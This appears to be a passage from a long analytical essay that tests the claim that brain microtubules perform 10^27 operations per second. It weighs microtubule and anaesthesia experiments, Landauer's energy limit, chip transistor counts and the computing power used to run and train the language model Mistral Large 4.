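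The group has also reported that microtubules can store information. *Cell Responsiveness to Physical Energies* describes an experiment with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which measures tiny currents through a very fine tip. The experiment found about 500 distinct "bits" in one microtubule, distinguishable to within two trillionths of an ampere. If these are 500 levels of current, as the wording suggests, they amount to about nine binary digits, since nine digits can label 512 levels. Even 500 separate binary digits would be far fewer than the roughly 3,250 tubulins in a microtubule two micrometres long. The result suggests that a microtubule can have several electrical states, but it does not show that each tubulin stores an independent bit.

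Bandyopadhyay's experiments on cultured neurons come closest to supporting the claim that cells use these signals. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) summarises two of the results. Megahertz and gigahertz oscillations in microtubules matched the firing of axons better than the membrane voltage did, even in other neurons. Applying electromagnetic waves at the microtubules' resonant frequencies changed the voltage difference between two neighbouring neurons.

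The second result is more informative because the researchers intervened rather than just looking for a correlation. Still, a neuron might respond to an applied wave through its membrane or through slight heating. Researchers could check this by applying waves of equal power at other frequencies and repeating the test in neurons whose microtubules had been dismantled. Ma and Wang consider the work important support for the idea that microtubule resonances affect neurons, but say other laboratories still need to establish whether the effects are stable and reproducible.

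### Ultraviolet light in tubulin

Other researchers have studied how microtubules interact with light. Each tubulin contains eight units of tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it at a longer wavelength. The absorbed energy can also pass from one tryptophan to another before it is emitted.

In 2023, Kalra and colleagues used this fluorescence to estimate how far the energy travels. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives their result as 6.6 nanometres, which fell to 5.6 with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. Ma and Wang argue that ordinary hopping between molecules cannot easily explain such a distance, and that quantum effects probably contribute.

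The experiment shows that energy moves through part of the lattice, and that anaesthetics can affect this movement. But the energy typically travels only 6.6 nanometres, which is less than the length of one tubulin. Some of it will go further, but a signal would have to travel much further than 6.6 nanometres to carry information along a microtubule. The energy lasts only about 10^-8 seconds, a tenth of the time that an event takes in the 2014 version of Orch OR.

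*Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for superradiance, in which many molecules share their excitation and emit light faster together than any of them would alone. The molecules lose less energy in other ways when their collective emission is brighter, so superradiance should raise the proportion of absorbed light that they re-emit.

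They tested this with tubulin from pig brains, as separate units and assembled into microtubules averaging two micrometres long. They averaged measurements from five fresh solutions of each sample. Tryptophan absorbs only 49 per cent of the light that tubulin absorbs at the wavelength they used, so they also calculated the yield from tryptophan alone. Microtubules scatter light, which makes their absorption uncertain, so they reported the yield for microtubules as a range.

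| Sample | Light returned, all absorption | Light returned, tryptophan only |
|---|---|---|
| Free tryptophan | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Separate tubulins | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Microtubules | 10.3% to 12.0% | 15.7% to 19.5% |

Assembling tubulins into microtubules therefore raised the yield by about 50 to 85 per cent. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* makes the increase look much larger by comparing 6.8 per cent for tubulin with 17.6 per cent for microtubules, but the tubulin figure includes all absorption, while the microtubule figure includes only absorption by tryptophan.

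Babcock and colleagues also used computer calculations to predict strong superradiance in much larger structures, including bundles of microtubules like those in axons and a model with more than 100,000 tryptophans. The laboratory measurements support the calculations only for single microtubules. In the calculations, the brightest states emit light within hundreds of femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a nanosecond).

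That speed does not by itself justify a higher count of operations, because a tryptophan network that has emitted its light can do nothing more until it absorbs another ultraviolet photon. Living cells do produce very faint light, partly through reactions involving oxygen, but Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between this light, the cell's metabolism and the tryptophan networks is far from clear.

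Khan and colleagues say that such experiments have verified quantum coherence in microtubules at room temperature. The experiments provide evidence of collective quantum behaviour in light-excited electrons, but they do not show tubulins holding and switching the states counted in the 10^27 figure. Because they used purified protein, they also could not show whether a neuron responds.

### Anaesthetised rats and mice

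Hameroff's theory makes a prediction about whole animals. If anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disturbing microtubules, drugs that stabilise microtubules might make anaesthetics less effective.

Khan and colleagues tested this in eight male rats. They repeatedly gave each rat 4 per cent isoflurane and timed how long it took to lose its righting reflex, the ability to turn over when placed on its back. After several sessions, they injected the rat with epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain, and continued the sessions. The researchers timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

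Seven of the eight rats took longer on average after the drug. The mean increase was 69 seconds (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds). The standardised effect was very large at 1.9, meaning the difference was almost twice the typical spread of the measurements.

Every drug session came after the sessions without the drug, which is a weakness because rats can become tolerant of isoflurane with repeated use. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could have added at most about 40 seconds, less than the 69-second increase they observed. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the increase fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, which includes 40.

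Khan and colleagues may also have underestimated tolerance. They tested four other rats that never received the drug. After a 41-day break, these rats had sessions every two or three days, and the time they took to lose the reflex rose by 4.5 seconds per day. By the method the researchers used for their own estimate, that rate would add 72 seconds over sixteen days, enough to explain the whole effect. Other comparisons in the same four rats suggested that frequent sessions had the opposite effect, so the size of the tolerance is very uncertain. A second group on the same schedule, given only drug-free injections, would have dealt with the problem.

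*Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, published in 2025, did use separate groups. Twelve mice received epothilone D, a drug closely related to the one given to the rats, every day for two weeks, and twelve received salt water. The concentration of isoflurane at which half the mice lost the righting reflex was 0.75 per cent in the epothilone D group and 0.97 per cent in the salt water group. The stabiliser made the mice more sensitive to isoflurane, the opposite of the prediction.

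Paclitaxel, another stabiliser, moved the result slightly the other way, from 0.98 to 1.05 per cent. Neither drug significantly changed the time the mice took to lose the reflex, the measure used in the rat study. Vinblastine, which breaks microtubules down, shortened that time from about 211 seconds to 97, as the theory predicts.

*Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that did the rat study, says that the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" an interaction between microtubule drugs and isoflurane. Ma and Wang call the mouse study a broad replication. It supports the general idea that drugs acting on microtubules can change an animal's response to anaesthetics. But the more specific prediction that stabilising microtubules protects against anaesthesia failed for one of the two stabilisers and held only weakly for the other.

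Evidence from people is similarly mixed. Khan and colleagues describe a study of breast cancer patients who had received taxanes, a family of stabilisers that includes paclitaxel. During surgery, their blood pressure rose more than other patients' when the surgeon cut the skin, and they needed more opioid painkillers. The two groups did not differ significantly in heart rate or amount of anaesthetic.

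Even a consistent effect would not show that tubulins compute, because microtubules could influence anaesthesia through transport, which does not require tubulins to switch states. Dubey, Datta and colleagues (2024), in *In vivo changes in zebrafish anesthetic sensitivity*, studied young fish without a motor protein that carries mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, along microtubules. These fish were more sensitive to the anaesthetics propofol and etomidate and less sensitive to the sedative dexmedetomidine, but their response to ketamine was unchanged. Propofol also slowed the transport of mitochondria in normal fish neurons.

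### An experiment that would test the claim

Most of the experiments supporters propose would test for a signal that disappears along with consciousness. Khan and colleagues suggest shining light on the brains of living animals to see whether a microtubule resonance weakens under anaesthesia. Ma and Wang want several laboratories to test different anaesthetics at a range of doses while recording brain activity, with the analysis fixed in advance. If stronger anaesthetics suppressed the microtubule signal more, that would count in favour of Orch OR. So far, only computer modelling has shown such a relationship, and even if experiments confirmed it, the signal could be a by-product of activity elsewhere in the neuron.

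To show that neurons use tubulin's states, researchers would have to change those states and nothing else. They could set the tubulins in a living neuron to one pattern, then to another with the same number of tubulins in each state, and give the neuron the same inputs both times. If the neuron reliably fired differently, the arrangement of the states would affect its firing. They would also have to check that transport, the cell's shape and the channels in its membrane had stayed the same.

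A genetic version might be easier. Biologists would design a tubulin that builds normal microtubules and supports normal transport but cannot switch its dipole. If neurons made with it processed their inputs normally, fast switching would be unnecessary, at least for the tasks tested. Researchers have already done this kind of experiment on another possible target of isoflurane, a calcium channel. Changing a single unit of the channel stopped isoflurane from activating it, and mice with a version that did not respond to the drug were harder to anaesthetise. Nobody yet knows whether tubulin's dipole switches, or which change to tubulin would prevent it.

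A positive result would be evidence that microtubules compute, but it would not establish how many operations they perform. Researchers would also need to vary how often the pattern changed and find the rate above which faster changes made no difference to the neuron. If that rate were a hundred times a second, the original count would be ten million times too high.

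## What the brain's energy budget allows

The brain's power supply limits how fast tubulins could compute, because erasing information must give off heat and the brain can't give off more heat than that supply provides. This limit can be calculated without knowing how microtubules work, so it holds whatever experiments on them find.

### The cost of erasing a bit

A computer erases a bit when it sets the bit to zero without recording its previous value. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69.

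Erasing a bit takes energy because of entropy, which measures how many states a system could be in. Before the erasure the bit could be in two states, and afterwards only one, so its entropy falls. Total entropy never falls, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which takes energy. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel describes temperature as the exchange rate, meaning the energy needed to push a unit of entropy into the surroundings. The brain could store some entropy in parts of itself that hold no information, but these would soon fill up because the brain works continuously.

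Some researchers dispute the assumptions behind Landauer's principle, but Carlsmith understands that experts widely accept it, and several experiments seem to confirm it.

The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin (37 °C). Riedel points out that cold air outside the head doesn't lower the cost, because the entropy has to leave through the skull and blood. Most estimates of the brain's power use are between 10 and 20 watts. Carlsmith takes the higher figure:

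1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.69 = 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

20 watts ÷ 3 × 10^-21 joules = 7 × 10^21 bits per second

This ceiling is generous, since perhaps 40 per cent of the brain's energy goes on upkeep, such as making proteins. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) starts from 10 watts and gets 3 × 10^21 bits per second.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, put the limit at 1.6 × 10^22, more than twice Carlsmith's figure. He also assumed 20 watts and body temperature, but his minimum energy per bit was 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, less than half of kT ln 2 at 310 kelvin. He doesn't show his working, but he probably used the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.30) by mistake instead of the natural logarithm (0.69), since that gives this number. The difference hardly matters here because 10^27 is more than 60,000 times even Sandberg's higher limit.

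### The power that 10^27 operations would need

If the brain performed 10^27 operations per second and each erased one bit, it would need about 3 megawatts, roughly 150,000 times its supply. That much heat would boil the brain in a fraction of a second. Sandberg notes that the bloodstream has little cooling capacity to spare even at 20 watts. The table repeats the calculation for the other published totals.

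| Version of the tubulin count | Operations per second | Minimum power at one bit each | Multiple of 20 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hameroff's 2009 talk | 10^25 | 30 kilowatts | 1,500 |
| Penrose and Hameroff, 2011 | 10^26 | 300 kilowatts | 15,000 |
| Hameroff, 1998 and 2001 | 10^27 | 3 megawatts | 150,000 |
| Tuszynski, 2006 | 10^28 | 30 megawatts | 1.5 million |

Real switches would probably need more than the minimum energy of kT ln 2. According to the online essay *Brain Efficiency*, that amount is enough only for a switch that is infinitely slow or no more reliable than a coin toss. The essay uses 0.1 to 1 electronvolt per bit, about 5 to 50 times the minimum. One molecule of ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, releases about 25 kT, which is within that range. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second. If each switching operation used one molecule, 10^27 operations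 per second would take five million times as many.

If the operations are irreversible, the brain cannot perform 10^27 of them per second. That figure, sometimes called an upper bound, is five orders of magnitude above a limit set by physics.

Hameroff and Penrose later proposed that proteins store bits in electric dipoles rather than in their shapes. This doesn't remove the problem, because Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit is the same however a protein stores it.

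The energy ceiling would still allow tubulins to switch more slowly. Hameroff's original inputs give 10^18 tubulins in the brain, so each could erase about 7,000 bits a second. At the 650 vibrations per second that he listed as observed, they would together need only about 2 watts. The 2014 inputs give 10^20 tubulins, each of which could erase only about 70 bits a second. The energy argument therefore counts against switching rates of 10^7 or 10^9 per second, but it doesn't rule out all computation in microtubules.

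### Reversible operations

Some operations erase no information. Flipping a bit is reversible, because the result determines the original value. Addition normally loses information, since 5 could have come from 2 + 3 or 1 + 4, but a computer that keeps one input along with the sum can recover the other.

In principle, a computer can carry out any calculation in reversible steps. Riedel cites Charles Bennett's 1989 method, which stores intermediate results and later undoes the steps that produced them. It needs extra memory and makes the calculation take at most two or three times as long. Landauer's principle therefore doesn't forbid 10^27 operations per second on 20 watts if nearly all of them are reversible.

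The cellular automaton behind the tubulin count doesn't seem to be reversible, since many different arrangements of a tubulin's neighbours can lead to the same next state. Even if each operation lost only a thousandth of a bit of information on average, 10^27 operations per second would need 3 kilowatts.

A reversible version would also have to waste almost no energy in other ways. Dividing 20 watts among 10^27 operations per second leaves 2 × 10^-26 joules for each. That is about five millionths of kT, where kT is roughly the energy of a single molecule's random thermal motion. Correcting mistakes would use some of this energy, because it erases information. The 20 watts would allow at most one erasure for every 150,000 operations.

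Engineers are a long way from building anything like this. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, told an interviewer that useful machines would make today's best devices look as crude as chiselled stone tablets. According to Carlsmith, Frank sees the trade-off between energy and speed as the biggest challenge, which poses a difficulty for a theory in which proteins switch every nanosecond.

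However, Frank does not rule out reversible processes in the brain. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank January 22 2020* (2020), he suggests that chemical reactions close to equilibrium might do something useful while releasing less than kT per operation, though they might not happen at a high rate. Such reactions also run backwards almost as often as forwards, so counting every step would greatly overstate their net progress.

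If tubulins performed reversible logic and the cell used the results, the switching would be useful computation, and the energy argument would not refute the count. But supporters of the count would then be claiming that the brain contains a computer far more efficient than any engineers know how to build.

### Switching driven by heat or quantum processes

Tubulins could also switch without using the brain's fuel if heat drove the switching, because the energy would come from the surroundings and return to them. According to *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to *Brain Efficiency*, taking in a random bit from heat even yields energy, just as erasing one requires it.

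Tubulins could easily make 10^27 random flips a second, but these would be physical events rather than computations, like the vibrations of the atoms in an abacus. A tubulin that flips at random doesn't carry information about its neighbours or anything else the neuron needs. To use it as a memory, the cell would have to replace the random value with a meaningful one, and removing the random value takes at least as much energy as the cell gained by taking it in.

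The brain might use randomness, for example to vary its choices. Even then, a random flip would matter only if something in the cell responded to it. Recording 10^27 flips a second in a limited memory would mean constantly overwriting old records, and erasing them takes energy.

Another possible reply is that the steps of a quantum computation are reversible, so they erase no information until a measurement or collapse ends the computation. Sandberg lists quantum computing as a way around Landauer's limit, although correcting errors still takes energy. The reply helps Orch OR more than it helps the classical count of 10^27.

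The energy needed for Orch OR depends on how often its conscious events occur. These estimates assume that events follow one another without a break and that each participating tubulin must be reset before the next event. With one event every 25 milliseconds, as in the original theory, the resets would need only a few billionths of a watt. The 2014 version allows an event every 10^-7 seconds, each involving about 10^15 tubulins. Resetting 10^22 tubulins a second would need at least 30 watts, more than the whole brain uses. The problem would not arise if events were less frequent, or if the tubulins could be prepared without erasing their previous states.

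### Why experts expect many erasures

Carlsmith asked several physicists and computer scientists whether the brain's computation is likely to erase many bits. The physicist Jared Kaplan expected any computing system to erase roughly one bit per operation, because there are few complicated things it can do with a single bit before discarding it.

Riedel thought that the brain's tasks themselves involve discarding information. When a rock flies towards someone's head, trillions of photons carry information about it to their eyes, but the brain only needs to decide whether to dodge left or right. He also pointed out that the software that people write to get things done contains many irreversible steps.

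Paul Christiano doubted that irreversible operations are the natural default. He argued that if evolution had access to reversible mechanisms, brains might have relied on them from the start and never needed to convert from another design. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats reversibility as a difficult addition. But the hardware would still have to waste very little energy, and Christiano listed a difficulty with that. An ordinary computer can use energy to force a component into a known state, while a reversible one has to work with whatever state the component is in.

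The parts of the brain that biologists understand best are far less efficient than this. A typical cortical spike releases 10^10 to 10^11 kT, but the physicist David Wolpert regards it as sending a single bit. Kaplan noted that the brain is warm, has large components, and relies on diffusion, which always increases entropy. Some molecular machinery is much more efficient. According to one analysis that Carlsmith cites, protein synthesis uses only about ten times Landauer's minimum. That makes efficient computing by proteins less far-fetched, but it is still far more energy than five millionths of kT per step.

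No one knows how many bits the brain erases. Sandberg cites a simple model of spiking neurons that loses about one bit per neuron per spike. If each neuron spikes once per second, the whole brain loses 10^11 bits per second. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* suggests that a network as large as the brain might need only 10^12 irreversible operations per second if it did the rest reversibly. Both figures are about ten orders of magnitude below the ceiling, so the brain may never come close to it.

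### From bit erasures to FLOP/s

The ceiling of 7 × 10^21 doesn't strictly limit what a machine would need, which is the limit forecasters want. Carlsmith explains why by extending his analogy of the brick bridge. Suppose that every brick needs a pound of mortar, and that the builders of an old bridge used no more than 100,000 pounds of it. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks must be enough to build another. But if it is steel, knowing how much mortar they used is little help in working out how many bricks would replace it.

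Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so an energy budget limits the number of FLOPs a computer can perform. An ordinary FLOP on two 8-bit numbers replaces sixteen bits with eight, so it erases at least eight. A computer running on 20 watts at body temperature could therefore perform at most about 9 × 10^20 such FLOPs a second. With current designs for digital multiplication, which erase about 512 bits per operation, the limit would be about 10^19. These limits would apply to the brain only if its operations resembled FLOPs.

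A task could take far more FLOPs than the number of bits it has to erase. For example, factoring the product of two primes can take an enormous number of FLOPs, but it need not erase any information, because the product and its prime factors determine each other.

Turning the ceiling into a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce it. Kaplan and Riedel found both assumptions plausible. Riedel's confidence depended on the brain using digital or analog computation that a digital computer can simulate without much extra work, and he said he would find it fairly shocking if it did not. Wolpert was more cautious. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), he describes scientists as "basically clueless about how the brain's computation works".

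Carlsmith finds it more persuasive to argue directly from the energy that the brain's mechanisms use. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. The brain uses at most 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second, so fewer than 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s would then be enough to match it. This argument relies on a judgement about how efficient the brain's mechanisms are, but not on Landauer's principle.

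Emulating a brain can require more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s without breaking any physical law, because a computer must calculate molecular movements that happen by themselves in a brain. But Carlsmith thinks a machine is very unlikely to need more than that to match what the brain can do, and he suspects that even 10^20 FLOP/s is more than enough.

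## Whether matching the brain's work requires copying its parts

The synapse and tubulin estimates both multiply the number of components by the rate at which each one acts. Nobody knows the brain's true computing power, so neither estimate can be checked against it. But the speeds of computer chips are published, so anyone can test the method on a chip.

### Counting the parts of a chip

Nvidia's V100 processor has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, the tiny switches that make up digital circuits. Its clock ticks a little more than 10^9 times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick, as Hameroff does for tubulins, gives:

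2 × 10^10 transistors × 10^9 switches per second = 2 × 10^19 operations per second

The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the count is 200,000 times too high, even though the number of transistors and the clock speed are right.

The error comes from counting every switch as a full arithmetic operation. At 10^9 ticks per second, the V100 completes about 100,000 FLOPs per tick. Even if each FLOP took 30,000 transistors, ten times as many as an 8-bit multiplier, the arithmetic circuits would contain only 15 per cent of the chip's transistors. The rest mostly store numbers, move them and control the order of the work, and many don't switch at every tick.

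The tubulin count makes the same assumption about a component that scientists understand far less well. A count of switches can be far from a machine's useful speed even when every input is accurate. Dividing 10^27 by 200,000 wouldn't necessarily correct the estimate, because that factor depends on how Nvidia designed the V100.

The result is similar for the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor. It has about 3,500 main transistors and usually ran at about a million ticks per second, so the method gives 3.5 × 10^9 operations per second. Its fastest instructions take two ticks, so it can run at most about 500,000 instructions per second, 7,000 times fewer than the method's figure.

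Simulating the 6502 transistor by transistor is also very slow. One such simulation ran about a million times slower than the speed of the host computer would suggest. The program has to work out the state of thousands of transistors, often several times, to advance the chip by one tick. A program that reproduces only the chip's instructions does far less work and can run the same video games at full speed on an ordinary computer. A person who knew only the first program would greatly overestimate how much computing power the games need.

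Engineers know which program to choose because they designed the chip around its instructions. Brains come with no such design, and detailed measurements may not reveal one. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which neuroscientists studied a simulated 6502 chip with the methods they use on brains. They could observe and change anything in it, and they found interesting patterns, but their methods did not reveal how the chip organises its processing. Researchers who could record every tubulin in a neuron might have the same difficulty working out which changes matter.

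### Counting too little

A count can also be too low if each component does more than the counter assumes. The V100 has 640 tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers. Counting one operation per core per tick gives 6.4 × 10^11 per second. This is less than a hundredth of the chip's real speed, because each core performs 128 FLOPs per tick.

The synapse count would involve this mistake if a spike triggered much more useful processing than the 1 to 100 FLOPs assigned to it. Physical processes can do some calculations with very few parts. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar points out that an analog circuit can add two numbers with a single wire, because currents that meet in a wire add together. A digital circuit needs many transistors to do the same.

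Rosa Cao, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, observed that digital computers achieve their speed and reliability by ignoring many details of what happens inside them. A transistor's exact voltage doesn't matter as long as it is clearly high or clearly low. Nothing required brains to evolve that way, so a brain might use details that a chip is designed to suppress.

The tests on chips are therefore evidence against the tubulin method, but they don't show that the synapse count is right. Machines that already do a task are a better guide to how much computing power it needs.

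### The computing power of a language model

If a computer can do a task at a certain number of operations per second, that number is enough for the task, however the brain does it. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler used this idea to compare the brain with deep-learning systems that recognised images, transcribed speech and translated text. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough to match the brain's capacity. Each of those systems did one narrow job, whereas a language model can write, translate, program and answer questions.

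Mistral Large 4, a language model from the French company Mistral, is a useful example because its size is public. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Mistral released them on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model contains 128 specialised sub-networks called experts, but at each step it uses only four of them, plus one shared expert.

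Mistral (2026) gives the model 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at a time. A report on the preview version by Gerke, in *Large 4*, put the active number at 49 billion, a difference too small to matter here. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it multiplies every active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, so each parameter needs about two FLOPs:

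52 billion active parameters × 2 FLOPs = about 10^11 FLOPs per token

10^11 FLOPs per token × 100 tokens per second = 10^13 FLOP/s

The assumed speed of 100 tokens per second is generous. It is roughly 75 English words a second, about thirty times as fast as people normally speak. But models often write long passages of working before they answer, so they may need a speed like this to match a person's pace.

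The figure of 10^13 FLOP/s leaves out some computation. The model compares each new token with earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer, and the text can be up to a million tokens long. A difficult job might also use several copies of the model at once. If these additions multiplied the total by a hundred, it would reach 10^15 FLOP/s, the common central estimate for the brain.

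One could instead count all the operations the hardware can perform. The model needs a large machine because all its parameters have to be in memory, including those of the experts it isn't using. The examples in its documentation use eight graphics processors. Eight of the fastest accelerators Sharma describes could together perform 4 × 10^17 low-precision operations per second.

Sharma also estimates the computing power of all the world's AI hardware in 2024. He starts from the electricity that data centres used, subtracts cooling and other overheads, and assumes that AI used 5 to 30 per cent of the rest, at 10^12 FLOPs per joule. This gives between 1.8 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s. If humanity used its entire energy supply for AI at the same efficiency, the total would be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s.

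| Computing power counted | FLOP/s | How many times smaller than 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 writing 100 tokens per second | 10^13 | 100 trillion |
| Eight of the fastest accelerators, at peak | 4 × 10^17 | 2.5 billion |
| All AI hardware in 2024, estimated by Sharma | 1.8 × 10^21 to 1.1 × 10^22 | 90,000 to 560,000 |
| Humanity's whole energy supply, estimated by Sharma | 2 × 10^25 | 50 |

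The AI hardware of 2024 served millions of people at the same time. If a machine needed 10^27 FLOP/s to write a letter or translate a page as well as a person, all of that hardware working together could not have done either task.

### What the models can do with it

Gerke reports that Mistral Large 4 solved 18 of 19 problems within 40 minutes in a computer security test, while the second-placed open-weight model solved 16. Mistral Large 4 succeeded 59.9 per cent of the time on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out multi-step jobs largely on its own, compared with 6.3 per cent for Mistral's previous model.

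These results need some caution because, as news.at notes, they all come from Mistral. They also compare the model only with other models, so they don't show that it does the work as well as a person. Its success rate of 59.9 per cent means it failed about two jobs in five, which few employers would accept from an employee.

Gerke writes that models from OpenAI and Anthropic are better than Mistral Large 4 at software development, and that Chinese open-weight models score higher on a general index of ability. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose the sizes of their leading models, so nobody outside the companies can repeat the calculation for them. But a model with a hundred times as many active parameters would still need only 10^15 FLOP/s at the same speed. The world's total supply of AI hardware also limits how much computing power any one user's copy could be using.

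A machine therefore doesn't need 10^27 FLOP/s for the tasks that these models do well. We can't infer from the models' success how often tubulins switch in the brain of someone doing the same task. They might still switch 10^27 times a second, just as the V100's transistors switch far more often than the chip completes a FLOP.

A defender of the high figure could object that language models have an unfair advantage because they learn from text that people wrote. A schoolchild with a table of logarithms can find in seconds an answer that once took somebody hours to calculate, but the lookup time is a poor measure of the work of making the table. Similarly, a model might need little computation because human brains have already done the hard part.

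This objection has some merit, especially for questions whose answers are already in the training text. It is less convincing when the model writes a new program or a letter about last week's events, because it must at least combine what it has learned in a new way. People also learn most of what they know from others. The objection would be strongest for original discoveries, since nobody has written them down for a model to copy.

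### The cost of training

Training a model takes vastly more computation than running it, so one might look there for the missing operations. Gerke reports that Mistral used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors. Sharma's figures for power and efficiency imply that each one sustains about 10^15 FLOP/s, or nearly 4 × 10^18 for all of them. If training lasted three months, which is only an assumption, it would have taken:

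4 × 10^18 FLOP/s × 8 million seconds = about 3 × 10^25 FLOPs

The model would have to write 100 tokens a second for almost 100,000 years to use as much computation as its training did. A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second performs about 6 × 10^23 operations in its first twenty years. On these assumptions, Mistral used about fifty times as much computation to train its model as the brain does in those twenty years.

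A forecast based only on the 10^13 FLOP/s needed to run the model would therefore leave out most of the computation needed to create it. But the training computation is still far too small to support the tubulin figure. A brain performing 10^27 operations per second would do the equivalent of the whole training run in about three hundredths of a second.

The comparison is also uneven because evolution has already shaped a newborn brain's structure and some of its behaviour, and counting only twenty years of one person's life leaves that out. A developer who had to repeat some of evolution's work could need far more total computation to create the system, spread over a long period, but not necessarily more FLOP/s to run it afterwards.

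### What machines do less well

The evidence is weaker for tasks that machines do unreliably. When a model completes 59.9 per cent of its jobs, it remains unclear whether 10^13 FLOP/s is enough for the other 40.1 per cent. The model might need better training, more time or a larger network to complete them. The AutomationBench results alone aren't enough to tell which, but the score rose from 6.3 per cent in one generation of the model, which suggests that failure on a test is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

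Language models also provide little evidence about physical skills. To catch a ball or cross a crowded room, a person has to combine sight, touch and balance and keep adjusting their movements. Markus Meister, one of Carlsmith's experts, estimated that the brain sends out only about 10 to 40 bits per second for various kinds of movement. But a short output can take a great deal of calculation, as it does in factoring. A working robot would provide better evidence, though its performance would depend on its sensors, motors and training as well as the speed of its processor.

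People also seem to learn from far fewer examples. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games of Go against itself in training. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. This might be because the brain uses a better learning method, starts with more useful structure or does more computation for each example.

If the brain does more computation per example, machines might need more FLOP/s to learn as quickly as people do. However, a thousand times as much computation per example would raise 10^15 FLOP/s only to 10^18. Reaching 10^27 would take a trillion times as much, and machines' need for more examples is not evidence of a gap that large.

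Some human ability might still need 10^27 FLOP/s even though writing and programming don't. That would be surprising, because all of these activities use the same kinds of neurons, with the same microtubules. Anyone who thinks that tubulins perform the extra computation would have to explain why machines can do so many tasks without it but would need it for the rest.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that the amount of computation the brain uses is a good upper bound on what a machine of similar ability would need, and it adjusts Carlsmith's estimate modestly downwards. The essay also cites widely differing views. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has claimed that very little computing power would be enough, while a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put the requirement orders of magnitude above the essay's own estimate.

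The upper bound is reasonable if engineers can reproduce the brain's useful steps efficiently or find better methods. It could be too low if the brain does some of its calculations through physical processes that use few resources but take many operations to simulate. Even if the bound holds, a machine might need far fewer operations than the brain uses.

### Performance and consciousness

Defenders of Orch OR can accept all of this and reply that their theory is about conscious experience and a kind of understanding that Penrose believes no computer program can have, not about how well a machine performs tasks. In their view, a machine could write excellent letters without feeling anything or understanding what it wrote.

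Part of the reply concerns experience, which Carlsmith deliberately leaves out by defining a task as a relation between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour. At 100 tokens a second, Mistral Large 4 could write 360,000 tokens in that time, and anyone could run the code to see whether it worked. Running it would not show whether the machine had any experience while writing it, and Carlsmith says that systems with the right outputs may or may not be conscious.

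A FLOP/s figure doesn't help determine whether a machine feels anything, because it measures only how much arithmetic the machine performs in a given time. Answering that question requires a theory of which physical processes are conscious. Some philosophers think the right computation is sufficient, whatever material it runs on. According to Orch OR, experience depends on the physical collapse of quantum states.

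Penrose's claim about understanding is different, because it should affect what people can do. It rests on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mathematician can see that such a statement is true, so the mathematician's mind can't simply be following those rules. Penrose developed the argument and concluded that human understanding involves a process that no computer can carry out.

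The usual objection is that the mathematician can see the statement is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent. If a human mind follows rules, they are presumably extremely complicated, and nobody knows what they are or whether they are consistent. Gödel's theorem could therefore apply to a person who cannot identify the statement they are unable to prove. Most scientists accept that a powerful enough computer could in principle do any cognitive task the brain does. Carlsmith assumes this without defending it, and names Lucas and Penrose among the doubters.

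If Penrose is right, there should be some tasks that people can do and ordinary computers never will. Each task that a machine learns to do doesn't require his non-computable process, but other tasks might still require it. A machine's failure wouldn't prove him right, since the cause might be poor training or slow hardware. If more computing power gradually improved the machine's performance, that would suggest the cause was a shortage of computation.

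Comparing FLOP/s can't settle this disagreement, because computer speed is how quickly a machine carries out a program's steps. If a process can't be written as a program, faster hardware would not enable a computer to reproduce it.

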